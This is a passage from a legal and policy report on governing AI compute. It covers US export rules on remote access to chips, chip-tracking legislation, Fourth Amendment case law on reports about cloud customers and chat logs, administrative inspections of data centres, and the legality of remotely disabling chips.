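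The rule also covers a data centre that trains a model for a restricted company, or trains one and then supplies it to such a company. Otherwise, the Shenzhen company could pay an intermediary to train the model and send over the weights. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

Most of the reporting requirements are in a different part of the rule. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that recipients headquartered in the US are exempt but must report monthly. Other data centres report mainly to their suppliers, which keep the records in case BIS asks for them. Unlike the 2024 proposal, the rule bases its requirements on who the customer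 is and how much compute it can use, and does not require anyone to notify the government when a particular training run begins.

A company could also stay below the limit. With 750 H100s running at 40 percent of 10^15 FLOP a second, it would need nearly 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP. Ten data centres of that size could do it in under six weeks. BIS adds up compute across "linked" sites that share workloads, so a training run spread over all ten should count. But if ten unrelated companies own the sites, the problem of split jobs that Heim and colleagues describe remains.

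The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 but the government never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that ending the scheme also removed an export control on the weights of advanced AI models.

### Whether BIS has the power

BIS used to advise that renting out compute was outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and notes that BIS appears to claim wider authority under the 2018 export law in its new rule. BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. That bill would authorize the Commerce Department to regulate remote access to controlled chips, according to a Reuters report in the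 Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

BIS now argues that its October 2023 rule already imposed the ban. That rule required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that BIS reads those words as covering chips whose computing power goes to such a company, even if the chips themselves do not. On this reading, some companies have been breaking the law for three years. The words can have that meaning, but this reading is hard to reconcile with the earlier advice, and a company that relied on that advice would have a sympathetic case.

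The new rule has a stronger legal basis where it controls the shipment of a chip, since BIS clearly has power over exports and may consider what the buyer will do with them. BIS had already used that power in a rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, which set conditions for licences to sell certain chips to China. One condition was that the recipient screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The legal basis is more doubtful when a foreign data centre already owns its chips and merely changes customers.

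The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of that doubt for the future. It might also help companies accused over past rentals, who could argue that Congress would not need to grant this power if BIS already had it. The Act was not among the three measures Scott cleared for the defence bill, but the AI Overwatch Act was. The White House helped to add provisions to the AI Overwatch Act against remote access by Chinese AI companies.

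### The argument over tracking

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say it would let the United States sell more chips. CAIS Action Fund argues that a government unable to track chips must either tolerate smuggling or block sales to regions where it is common, which pushes buyers there towards Chinese suppliers. It says that with tracking, the government could sell to Malaysia and still find out if the chips left. To that end, the bill asks Commerce to recommend looser export controls for chips that carry the tracking mechanisms. But Commerce only has to report any such recommendations to Congress, so exporters would have to meet the new requirement with no guarantee of looser controls.

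The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposed the 2025 version, expects tracking to reduce sales because foreign buyers won't want it. It also warns that US customers would probably receive the same chips, so an attacker who broke the mechanism might learn where the American military and hospitals keep theirs. Exempting domestic chips from the law doesn't fully remove this risk, because a manufacturer may find it easier to install the same firmware on every chip. The center's claim that the mechanisms would need extra components and noticeably slow the chips is weaker, at least for pings, because signing an occasional short message takes almost no computing and the June version doesn't require new hardware for location checks.

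The centre also said that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch. That claim went further than the study in the 2025 bill, but the bill's sponsors seem to have accepted enough of the criticism to rewrite the provision.

Whether the technology works is a separate dispute. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

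Foster's account is plausible, although he co-sponsored the bill and so has reason to remember the conversation favourably. Nvidia had already said that software for location verification was "technically feasible to develop", according to CAIS Action Fund, and weeks after his interview the company required foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. The two positions also conflict less than they seem to, because an engineer can be confident of building a ping check while a trade association doubts that it will work reliably on millions of chips in other people's data centres. The association's doubt is a good reason to run a trial before BIS attaches penalties to failed checks, but not to do nothing, because nobody can test the system at scale without deploying it.

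Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would be verified before the chip could connect. That would be much closer to the chip licences that CNAS and Petrie designed, and it would revive the objections that the kill-switch clause was meant to address.

The table treats a legal ban on an unlicensed transaction as a gate, even though people enforce it instead of a device.

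| Instrument | Gate, report or both | What it blocks | What it reports | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 cloud proposal | Report | No training runs | Large training runs by foreign customers | Unfinished when Trump revoked the order behind it |
| Chip Security Act, May 2025 | Both | Exports of chips without location verification | Credible signs of diversion or tampering | Replaced by later versions |
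| Chip Security Act, June 2026 | Gate at export; both if Commerce requires reports | Exports of chips without an approved mechanism | Chips that a mechanism can't account for | Final text of the defence bill not yet public |
| Remote-access rule | Both | Unlicensed chip shipments and large-scale compute for restricted companies | Monthly reports from exempt US-headquartered recipients in five countries | In force |
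| Remote Access Security Act | Neither by itself | Nothing until Commerce uses the new authority | Nothing until Commerce uses the new authority | Pending |
| Foster's planned bill | Gate, with reporting undecided | Use of an advanced GPU without a licence | Possibly each licence check | Not yet introduced |

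## Court rulings on reports about cloud customers

A law that makes cloud companies report on their customers gives the government information about businesses that nobody suspects of a crime. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, so it may limit such reporting. In US law, a search is a government intrusion on somebody's property, or on privacy that society accepts as reasonable, to obtain information. The main rulings concern bank records, phones and images of child abuse, so applying them to AI training requires analogy.

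The analysis has four questions:

1. Is the provider acting for the government? The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a company that looks through its customers' files for its own reasons.
2. Does the customer have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information?
3. Did the customer consent?
4. If there was a search, was it reasonable? Officials looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant. A judge may issue one only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence, and the warrant has to describe what they may search.

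The first question is about inspections by the provider itself. When officials demand records that a company already has, the demand is itself a government act, so the dispute is mostly about the other three questions.

### When a provider works for the government

Federal law requires online platforms to report any images of child sexual abuse they find, but doesn't require them to look for any. Cloud companies scan customers' files for known images of this kind, and defendants have often challenged these scans in court. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) applies the resulting decisions to companies that rent out computing power.

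In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Google was not a government agent when it compared the hashes of a customer's files with those of known images, because no statute compelled it to do so. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had an independent business purpose for monitoring its platform.

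The Supreme Court has given no clear test for when a company's search counts as a government search, and the appeals courts use different ones. The Ninth Circuit considers whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help. The Sixth Circuit counts a search as the government's if the government compelled it, the company cooperated with the government, or the company performed a public function.

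Lu concludes that a provider is probably safe if it reports only what it already knows, but may become a government agent if it has to inspect data that it does not normally inspect. The provider could argue that it has a business purpose for inspecting the data, which is to enforce its acceptable-use policy banning some malicious uses. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell services designed to keep their staff from seeing customers' data. If one of them began inspecting that data only after a law required it, this argument would be hard to believe.

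A company that searches its customers' files for its own reasons may pass on what it finds. Officials may look at the same material without a warrant, but they may not go beyond what the company saw unless they have one. The appeals courts disagree about how this rule applies when software flags a file and no employee opens it.

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), an official opened files that Google's system had flagged but nobody at Google had viewed. The Ninth Circuit held that he had gone beyond Google's search. The Sixth Circuit had held the opposite in *Miller*, reasoning that hash matching was so reliable that an official would learn nothing new by opening the files. The Fifth Circuit has ruled much like the Sixth, and the Tenth Circuit has ruled much like the Ninth.

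Software that recognises AI training would be harder to defend than hash matching, even in the Sixth Circuit. A hash match shows that a file is almost certainly identical to one that somebody has already identified, whereas a classifier only estimates what a job is. In the earlier example of a classifier that is 95 percent accurate, about five out of six flagged jobs weren't reportable. An official who opened the data behind one of those jobs would learn much that the software hadn't found.

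### Information that customers give to companies

Under the third-party doctrine, people who voluntarily give information to a company generally lose their Fourth Amendment protection for it. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), which is unrelated to the Google case of the same name, the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by his bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it ruled the same way on the phone numbers a person dials. The Court reasoned that both customers, by exposing the information to a company, had taken the risk that the company would tell the government.

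The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained a suspect's location records from his phone companies without a warrant. The records gave his position about 101 times a day, to within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that the records revealed much more than cheques or dialled numbers, and that he had not really chosen to share them, since people can hardly manage without a phone and using one creates the records automatically.

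The Court presented *Carpenter* as a narrow decision. According to Inside Privacy, a law blog, Chief Justice Roberts noted that it did not overrule the third-party doctrine or affect national-security cases. The national-security limit could matter because a government would probably defend AI reporting on those grounds. But it leaves open how the Fourth Amendment applies to such cases and doesn't exempt them.

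The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026 limits the doctrine further. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union, police got a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres of it in the hour around the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users. The police then requested data covering a longer period for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The data came from Location History, an optional Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

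The Court held, by six votes to three, that the police had carried out a search, even though they obtained only two hours of Chatrie's movements and got them from Google. Justice Kagan, writing for five of the six, found that everything in *Carpenter* applied at least as well here. The records were more precise than those in *Carpenter* and more clearly the user's own, because people consult and edit them like a journal. The police could also use them to look back at anybody's movements. She compared the records to the emails, documents, photographs and calendars that people keep on Google's servers.

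The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on, and that about two-thirds of account holders did not. Kagan replied that Google had repeatedly pressed people to use it without explaining how much it recorded. She added that nearly everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something. She also rejected the idea that police could have a few hours of data without any Fourth Amendment limits, because the amount of information doesn't matter once the Amendment applies.

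Justice Gorsuch, who cast the sixth vote, would have abandoned the privacy test and asked instead whether the records were Chatrie's property. He thought they were, partly because Google's terms described them as the user's information and allowed the user to edit, export or delete them.

In dissent, Justice Alito compared Location History to the bank records in the Court's 1976 case. Chatrie had let Google keep and use the data, and the police had asked for only two hours of it, centred on a public place. Justice Barrett agreed with him on this. Justice Thomas joined only the part of the dissent arguing that the Court shouldn't have decided the case. Alito also complained that the majority had given no way to tell whether other records, such as Amazon purchases or Google searches, are protected. That complaint is fair and applies to cloud records too.

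The Court did not decide whether the search was reasonable. It sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid at each of its three steps. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held at least the second and third steps invalid, because the police chose which users to examine without going back to a judge. Chatrie may gain nothing from winning, because courts can admit evidence that police obtained by relying on a warrant in good faith. The UNC School of Government expects that exception to apply (*Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026).

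### Whether a company's compute records are protected

The customer in a compute report is usually a company renting chips, rather than a person carrying a phone, as Chatrie was. The company could argue that its records are just as revealing, because they go back a long time and can expose its research plans. A developer that can't afford a data centre has little choice but to rent, and Kagan refused to treat signing up for a service as giving up protection. Before *Chatrie*, Lu had argued that sharing data with a cloud company becomes less voluntary as more of the economy depends on the cloud.

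The government would reply that both phone cases were about private life. People carry their phones to the doctor, to political meetings and to bed. Chip-hours are commercially sensitive but reveal none of that. The provider also creates the usage record for its own billing, though this point can't decide the matter alone, because the phone companies in *Carpenter* created their records for business purposes too. Finally, the Court left its 1976 and 1979 decisions in place, and a bill for chips is much more like a bank statement than a record of somebody's movements.

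The government has the better argument on monthly FLOP totals. *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, by WilmerHale, a law firm that filed a brief in *Chatrie* supporting neither side, predicts that courts will be more likely to protect material if users treat it as their own or if it reveals their personal activities. Users are unlikely to treat a FLOP total as their own, and it reveals little about their personal activities, whereas companies do treat their code and training data as their own.

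Some company records also contain information about staff. The 2024 cloud proposal would have required providers to report customers' IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Several appeals courts have held that nobody has a reasonable expectation of privacy in an IP address. The Seventh Circuit distinguished IP address data from phone location data because a user has to do something to create IP address data.

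*Chatrie* weakens that distinction, since Chatrie also had to turn Location History on. The service drew partly on IP addresses. A log of all an engineer's connections could show where she had been each day, which is much closer to what the Court protected. A regulator could avoid most of this problem by asking for the company's identity but not for individual sign-ins.

### Encrypted data

Lu's article came out in autumn 2025, several months before *Chatrie*. She thinks usage figures have little protection and encrypted content has much more. The total amount of compute, the hours rented and the payment details are like the numbers dialled in *Smith*, because the provider needs them for routine business. Training data and models are more like what was said on the call.

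Lu argues that when customers encrypt files to keep them private, courts should accept their expectation of privacy as reasonable, as they do when somebody locks a briefcase. A Texas federal court compared encrypted files to opaque containers in 2009. In 2014, a New York federal court treated the encryption and password on a laptop as support for a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu acknowledges in a footnote that the New York court still upheld the search because of the third-party doctrine, so that case supports her argument less than it first appears to.

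Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that encryption can't create a reasonable expectation of privacy. He compared it to writing in code or in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected. On this view, officials who lawfully have an encrypted message may decrypt it. Other scholars reply that an outsider can learn a language or guess a simple code but can't guess a modern encryption key, so encryption keeps people out as a lock does. Lu agrees and adds that since 2001 the Supreme Court has paid more attention to how digital technology differs from physical objects.

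*Chatrie* makes this dispute less important. Kagan's comments about emails and documents on Google's servers don't depend on encryption, so a customer could argue that its training data is its own documents. Those comments were comparisons and not part of what the Court had to decide, but five justices signed them. Kerr's argument would still help officials who lawfully obtained an encrypted file and broke the encryption themselves, but it is a much weaker justification for making a provider hand over the readable version.

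### Consent in a cloud contract

Some courts treat a customer's agreement to a provider's terms of service as consent to a search. In 2020, a California federal court held that a man had consented to Microsoft's scanning of his OneDrive folders by accepting terms that allowed it. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that email users kept their expectation of privacy even though the provider's terms let it access their information.

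A New York federal court took a middle position in *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014). It ruled that using a service could count as consent if the terms made clear that the provider would actively help the police, but not if they only mentioned law enforcement in passing. Lu finds no statement in the cloud terms of Amazon, Microsoft or Google that they will monitor customers' content for law enforcement, so the present terms may not amount to consent under *DiTomasso*.

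A government could order providers to add a clearer clause. A customer might then argue that its consent was not voluntary, because every provider had to require it. This objection would be reasonable, but a large AI developer whose lawyers had read the contract would get less sympathy than a consumer who accepted the terms while setting up a new phone.

### Three reports to the government

Suppose a biotechnology company rents 10,000 AI chips for 30 days. At the speed assumed for the 30-day licence, the chips would perform about 10^25 FLOP in that time, roughly the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The table shows what would probably happen under three different laws. The Supreme Court has settled how the Fourth Amendment applies to phone location, cheques and dialled numbers, but everything in the last two columns is inferred from those decisions and from the appeals courts' rulings on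 image scanning.

| The law requires the provider to | Is the provider a government agent? | Is it a search? |
|---|---|---|
| Report the customer's total FLOP | Makes little difference | Probably not |
| Report a training run it already knows about | Probably not | Probably not, if officials look no further |
| Inspect encrypted training data | Probably | Probably |

The law compels the provider to report an estimate of a customer's total FLOP, so the government is responsible for obtaining the figure. But the provider consults only its own bill to produce the estimate, so the figure resembles the bank's records in the 1976 case.

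This could change if the law required the counting to be done by a meter inside the customer's trusted execution environment. The customer could then argue that the government was taking information from a space the customer had closed to everyone else. The government couldn't answer this argument just by showing that the meter reported only one number, because the amount of information doesn't matter once the Fourth Amendment applies.

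A provider's engineers may know what a customer's training run is because they helped restart it after it failed. They learned this in the course of ordinary business, and under *Miller* (2020) a duty to report what a company has found doesn't make it a government agent. Lu reaches the same conclusion about the 2024 proposal, which would have required a report when a provider knew of a relevant training run. Officials could read what the engineers knew, but the report alone wouldn't entitle them to open the customer's saved weights.

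Much depends on how a reporting law defines "know". If it went further than export law and treated a provider as knowing whatever it could have found by looking, the provider would have to start looking, and it would be much harder to argue that it searched by choice.

**Encrypted training data.** Now suppose the law requires the provider to check whether the customer trained its model on the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. The provider has never inspected customers' data this way, so it is probably acting for the government. This customer has the strongest claim of the three because it also encrypted the data, kept the keys, and did not agree to an inspection in its contract.

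The inspection could still be lawful if it was reasonable. To get a warrant, the government would need probable cause to believe that this company's data contained evidence of a crime, and renting 10,000 chips is little evidence of one. A rule covering every large customer could not meet that standard, so the government would need an exception to the warrant requirement, such as the one for inspecting closely regulated businesses.

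Officials might instead seek a warrant for the name of every customer whose data contains a particular sequence. That would resemble the request for every phone near the credit union, because in both cases officials begin with a database and look for a suspect. The Fourth Circuit's decision on Chatrie's warrant could therefore affect AI cases, especially if the court specifies how much officials may narrow a list without returning to a judge.

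If only the customer has the encryption keys, the provider can't read the data without building a way around the encryption. Lu argues that forcing the provider to write such software would violate its freedom of speech.

Lu recommends technology that reports to a regulator only whether a customer has complied. A yes-or-no check inside a trusted execution environment would expose much less than an inspector reading the files, which should make it easier to defend as reasonable. But it may still be a search, because a program required by the government would read the customer's entire data set, even if it reported only yes or no.

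### The same questions for chat logs

A conversation with a hosted AI model is content, so it should get more protection than a record of how many chips somebody rented. OpenAI and Anthropic screen conversations under their own rules and for their own reasons. Anthropic was enforcing its rules when it found the 2025 espionage campaign and worked with the authorities, and *Bebris* suggests this wouldn't make it a government agent. A law ordering every developer to search all conversations for questions about weapons would be different, because the government would be compelling the search.

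The disagreement between *Wilson* and *Miller* (2020) also applies to automatic screening. If a classifier flags a conversation and no employee reads it, an official who opens it may need a warrant. Even the reasoning in *Miller* may not justify opening it without one, since a classifier's flag on a new conversation is less reliable than a match with a known image.

Officials may instead demand logs a company has already stored. The user's best argument is that old conversations are like the emails and documents in Kagan's comparison. People may return to old conversations, which can reveal a person's health, politics or relationships more directly than a list of places visited.

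The user's argument seems stronger, though the U.S. Supreme Court hasn't decided the point. The government could answer that an email provider only carries a message to somebody else, whereas an AI company receives the message and produces the reply, which makes it more like a bank that receives a cheque. But Google also processed location data to provide its services, and the Court still found that users had not truly shared it.

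Search histories are probably the closest comparison. Alito wrote that they fall squarely within the third-party doctrine and that the Court's decision doesn't appear to change this, but the UNC School of Government says *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on applying the doctrine to digital information. Colorado's highest court held in 2023 that police had meaningfully interfered with a defendant's interest in his search history by copying it. Gorsuch cited that case to show that digital records can be property. This approach could protect chat logs if users have similar rights to edit, export and delete them.

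Consent depends on what the company told its users. Members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme agree to monitoring, but letting OpenAI read their conversations doesn't by itself mean they consent to the police reading them. Under the *DiTomasso* approach, a court would look for a clear statement that the company would help law enforcement. OpenAI's rules on cybersecurity checks don't specify when it would give that help.

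Companies can also avoid some of these disputes by not keeping the records. In July 2025, Google moved Location History from its servers to users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly offer zero data retention to business customers. Under Anthropic's plan to let businesses store the data themselves, officials would have to demand the logs from the customer, who would learn about the investigation.

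## Court rulings on inspecting, tracking and disabling a company's equipment

US law treats visits by restaurant health inspectors and mine inspectors as administrative inspections, which are made to enforce regulations rather than to investigate a suspected crime. The Fourth Amendment applies to these inspections, but less strictly than to police searches. A court would probably apply the same law to an official who came to count AI chips, and perhaps to a meter that sent reports from inside a chip.

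### When an inspector needs a warrant

Inspectors usually need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal workplace-safety inspector asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing firm. The inspector had no warrant, and the agency had received no complaint. The manager refused, and the Supreme Court sided with the firm. Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* explains that the law covered practically every business in interstate commerce and let inspectors choose which ones to search and when.

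An inspection warrant is easier to get than a criminal search warrant. The agency must show that it chose the firm under a general plan with neutral criteria, but it doesn't need evidence that the firm broke the law. For instance, a regulator could plan to inspect a tenth of the US data centres that have more than 10,000 AI chips, chosen at random each year. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

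*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city law that required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court held that the owner must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty. It didn't prescribe a form for this review and expected few owners to ask for it.

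*Patel* poses a difficulty for a chip that enforces its own reporting. CNAS suggested that a chip lose its permission to run if the user refuses a legally required check. The user would then be penalized for refusing before anyone had heard their objection. The regulator could avoid this by letting the chip run while somebody independent considered the objection.

### Could an AI data centre be "closely regulated"?

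The Court makes an exception for industries under such close regulation that their owners can expect little privacy. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police checked a junkyard without a warrant and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the inspection because junkyards were closely regulated and the law met three conditions:

1. The government had a substantial interest in regulating the industry, in this case to reduce car theft.
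2. The regulation needed inspections without warrants, because stolen parts pass through a junkyard quickly.
3. The law limited the inspectors well enough to substitute for a warrant. They could come only during business hours and look only at certain records, vehicles and parts.

The Court said in *Patel* that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because nothing about running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public.

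AI data centres would be an unusual fifth closely regulated industry. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld surprise inspections of mines, the Court did not require a long history of regulation. It reasoned that otherwise a new and hazardous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify.

The Tenth Circuit's *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), a case about a Kansas kennel for training bird dogs, gives four factors: the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive and intrusive the regulation is, whether other jurisdictions regulate similarly, and the danger to the public if the industry were unregulated. The first three count against warrantless inspection of AI data centres. Officials have no tradition of inspecting them without warrants, no federal statute requires a US company to hold a licence to run AI chips, and a regulator would have few similar laws to cite. In the kennel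 case, the court found only nine states that allowed unannounced routine inspections of such kennels, and sent the case back for more evidence.

The government's best argument is danger, since OpenAI itself rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. However, the risk comes from particular models and users, and most of what data centres do is harmless. Appeals courts also disagree about how much weight to give danger. The Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat it as one factor, while the Eighth seems to require it.

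The Tenth Circuit reads *Patel* to mean that an inspection law can't by itself make an industry closely regulated, so Congress couldn't solve the problem just by ordering inspections. It would first have to pass other detailed rules, for instance on licensing, security and record-keeping. Under current law, an AI data centre probably doesn't count as closely regulated.

A dealer in export-controlled chips is a better candidate for surprise inspections. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Court upheld such inspections of gun dealers partly because they helped keep guns traceable and prevent sales to undesirable customers. Officials want to inspect chip dealers for much the same reasons.

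The outcome may also depend on how a court defines the industry. The Fifth Circuit has held that medicine as a whole is not closely regulated, but that doctors who prescribe controlled substances might be. Defining the industry as "data centres" would include companies that stream films. A law limited to clusters large enough to train the most capable models would be easier to defend, and under *Dewey*, courts give some weight to Congress's judgement when it aims a law narrowly at a dangerous activity.

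### Devices that report to the government

In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Ass'n v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016), the Seventh Circuit rejected a challenge by independent truckers to the electronic loggers that record driving hours. Federal law had limited those hours since 1935, and the judges found that trucking was closely regulated. Congress had required the loggers after years of drivers falsifying paper records.

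The rule also restricted what data is collected and how it is used. A logger records the truck's position only to within about a mile, when the engine starts, when the driver's duty status changes and once an hour on the road. Drivers and trucking companies keep the records, and officers may use them only to enforce the limits on drivers' hours. The Supreme Court declined to hear the truckers' appeal in June 2017, according to Holland & Knight (2017).

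The case offers less support for remote reporting than it seems to. The judges didn't decide whether requiring a logger is itself a search or a seizure. They reasoned that any search happens when an officer reads the data, and officers had read paper logs for generations. A chip that sends its records straight to BIS has no equivalent of that roadside check.

**Charter boats.** The US Commerce Department required charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico to send it their GPS position at least once an hour, day and night, even when the owner was using the boat privately. The Fifth Circuit set the rule aside in *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023). Equipment cost $3,000 and service another $40 to $75 a month, so first-year costs would have been 13 to 15 percent of a typical owner's net income of about $26,000.

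The judges found almost no benefit to justify the rule. Owners already had to report their trips, and the government's lawyer couldn't name one false report. Charter boats accounted for only 0.2 percent of the Gulf's annual fishing. The judges held that the fisheries statute didn't authorise the rule and that the department had ignored privacy objections from the public. They thought the rule very likely violated the Fourth Amendment, but expressly left that question undecided.

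**Lobster boats.** Maine requires lobstermen with federal permits to carry a tracker that sends their boat's position to the state whenever the boat is in the water. The First Circuit upheld this rule in November 2025. *Court sides with government regulators over tracking commercial lobster boats* (Noyes, 2025) reports that the judges called the searches "non-discretionary across the industry, minimally intrusive" and clear in timing and scope. The lobstermen argued that less invasive tracking would be enough. According to Courthouse News, the panel answered that their alternatives would still be warrantless searches, and that with goals like conservation, it is futile to try to determine the minimum tracking needed.

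This ruling is the closest to remote reporting from a chip, because the tracker transmits automatically to the government. But Maine Department of Marine Resources' *Brief in Opposition* (2026) explains that the state conceded that tracking is a search, and the lobstermen conceded that they work in a closely regulated industry. An AI company would contest the second point.

The ruling may not last, because one of the lobstermen, Frank Thompson, has asked the Supreme Court to review it. His lawyers were still pressing the request in July 2026. The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* warns that the decision would let any agency impose continuous GPS tracking on a closely regulated industry. That reading is reasonable, although it gives an industry more reason to contest the label "closely regulated".

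In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), residents of the Illinois city objected to electricity meters that recorded their use every 15 minutes. The Seventh Circuit held that this was a search, because the readings show when people are at home and what appliances they run. It still upheld the meters because the city collected the data to run its electricity grid rather than to investigate crimes, and its policy was to refuse police the data without a warrant or court order.

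The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or gave the police easier access. A power monitor like the one Kimpson tested on a GPU would need to take readings much more often than Naperville did. A company has less privacy in its data centre than a family has at home, but its lawyers would surely quote the warning.

**Airbnb.** In 2018, New York City passed a law to help it find illegal short-term rentals. It required home-rental websites such as Airbnb to give the city monthly records of their listings, including hosts' names, addresses and earnings. A federal judge blocked the law in January 2019, before it took effect. He found that the websites had their own Fourth Amendment interest in the records, and that taking so many without suspecting any particular host was probably unreasonable. The ruling has limited weight elsewhere because it was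 a preliminary decision by one trial judge and the parties later settled. A law requiring cloud companies to submit monthly records on every customer would face the same objection.

### What separated the outcomes

| | Better for the government | Worse for the government | Monitoring AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Truck positions to within a mile | Exact boat positions, even on private trips | Pings give a rough position for a machine, but workload logs reveal much more |
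| Purpose | Correcting records that drivers often falsified | Checking trip reports that nobody had shown to be false | Smuggling cases show a need to track exports, but there is less evidence about domestic use |
| Authority | Congress ordered the truck loggers | The fisheries statute didn't authorise GPS tracking | The Chip Security Act would cover exports only |
| Safeguards | Limits on who may use the data, and for what | New York took every host's records each month | The drafts protect confidentiality but set no limit on how long BIS keeps locations |

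Statutory authority may be the easiest of these to get right, and it decided the charter-boat case. It matters more now than when the truckers lost, because the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. A BIS official who ordered meters on domestic chips under a general export law would face much the same legal problem as the fisheries officials.

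Slobogin (2023), in *Administrative Regulation of Programmatic Policing*, argues that programmes that watch everybody should require an authorising law, a public rulemaking and equal treatment, largely in place of warrants. His example is Baltimore, where police hired planes to photograph the city every second and kept the pictures for 45 days. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit held, by eight votes to seven, that this needed a warrant. Slobogin points out that a warrant has to name a suspect or place, so a city-wide programme could never get one. Compulsory pings from every exported chip would also lack a suspect, and his approach suits them better than a warrant does. So far it is a scholar's proposal and doesn't bind courts.

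Safeguards matter partly because the people in the records often can't object. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans, 2018) says that under the third-party doctrine, only the business can assert rights over data it collects about its customers. It also reports that New York's taxi regulator released trip records in 2014 with the cab and driver numbers replaced by hashes. A computer scientist reversed all the hashes, and a student then matched the trips to photographs of celebrities in taxis. Hashed chip serial numbers could have the same weakness, because anyone with a list of serial numbers can hash each one and look for matches.

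### Switching a chip off

A gate raises a different legal question from a report because it blocks use of the chip. Under the Fourth Amendment, officials seize property when they meaningfully interfere with someone's possession of it. In *Soldal v. Cook County* (1992), sheriff's deputies helped a trailer-park owner disconnect a family's mobile home and tow it away. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a seizure, even though nobody had searched the home.

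Completely halting an AI chip would probably count as a seizure, because a chip that can't compute is worth very little. RAND's drop to 1 percent of normal speed might count as one too. The government could argue that a disabled chip never leaves its owner's building, but a clamped car also stays where it is, and its owner still can't drive it. A limit on how many chips may work together is more like an ordinary regulation, since the owner can still use each chip. No court seems to have ruled on remote disabling of this kind.

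A reasonable seizure is lawful, but the Fifth Amendment also requires the federal government to give the owner due process before taking property. This usually means notice of the reasons and a chance to answer them. To decide how much process is due, courts weigh three things under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): what the owner stands to lose, the risk of error and how far additional procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of that procedure.

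Suppose an official wants to disable 10,000 chips because they failed location checks. If the chips rent for $2 an hour each, every idle day costs the owner $480,000. The risk of error is considerable, because one routing change can make a whole site fail. The government would lose little by comparison if it waited a week for a hearing. At the speed assumed for the 30-day licence, even the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case could do only about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in a week, roughly 6 percent of the EU's threshold. On these numbers, the official should have to wait for a hearing before disabling the chips.

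In an emergency, the government can sometimes act before holding a hearing. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the Court let Massachusetts suspend a driver's licence for 90 days without a prior hearing because he had refused a breath test after a drunk-driving arrest. He could get a hearing immediately after the suspension. An official could similarly defend disabling chips before a hearing if somebody was using them in a cyberattack, but the argument is weaker for a training run with months to go.

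### Expiry and shutdown orders

A chip licence that expires looks milder than a shutdown order because the buyer knew about the expiry date, the same rule covers everyone, and no official has singled him out. The government could argue that it took nothing from him when the licence ended, since he bought only a chip that works while licensed.

This argument is strongest if renewal is automatic for anyone who meets published conditions. Due process then protects their claim to renewal, and a refusal requires reasons and a hearing, much as a shutdown order does. If officials may refuse for any reason, owners have less legal protection, but buyers also have much less reason to choose the chip.

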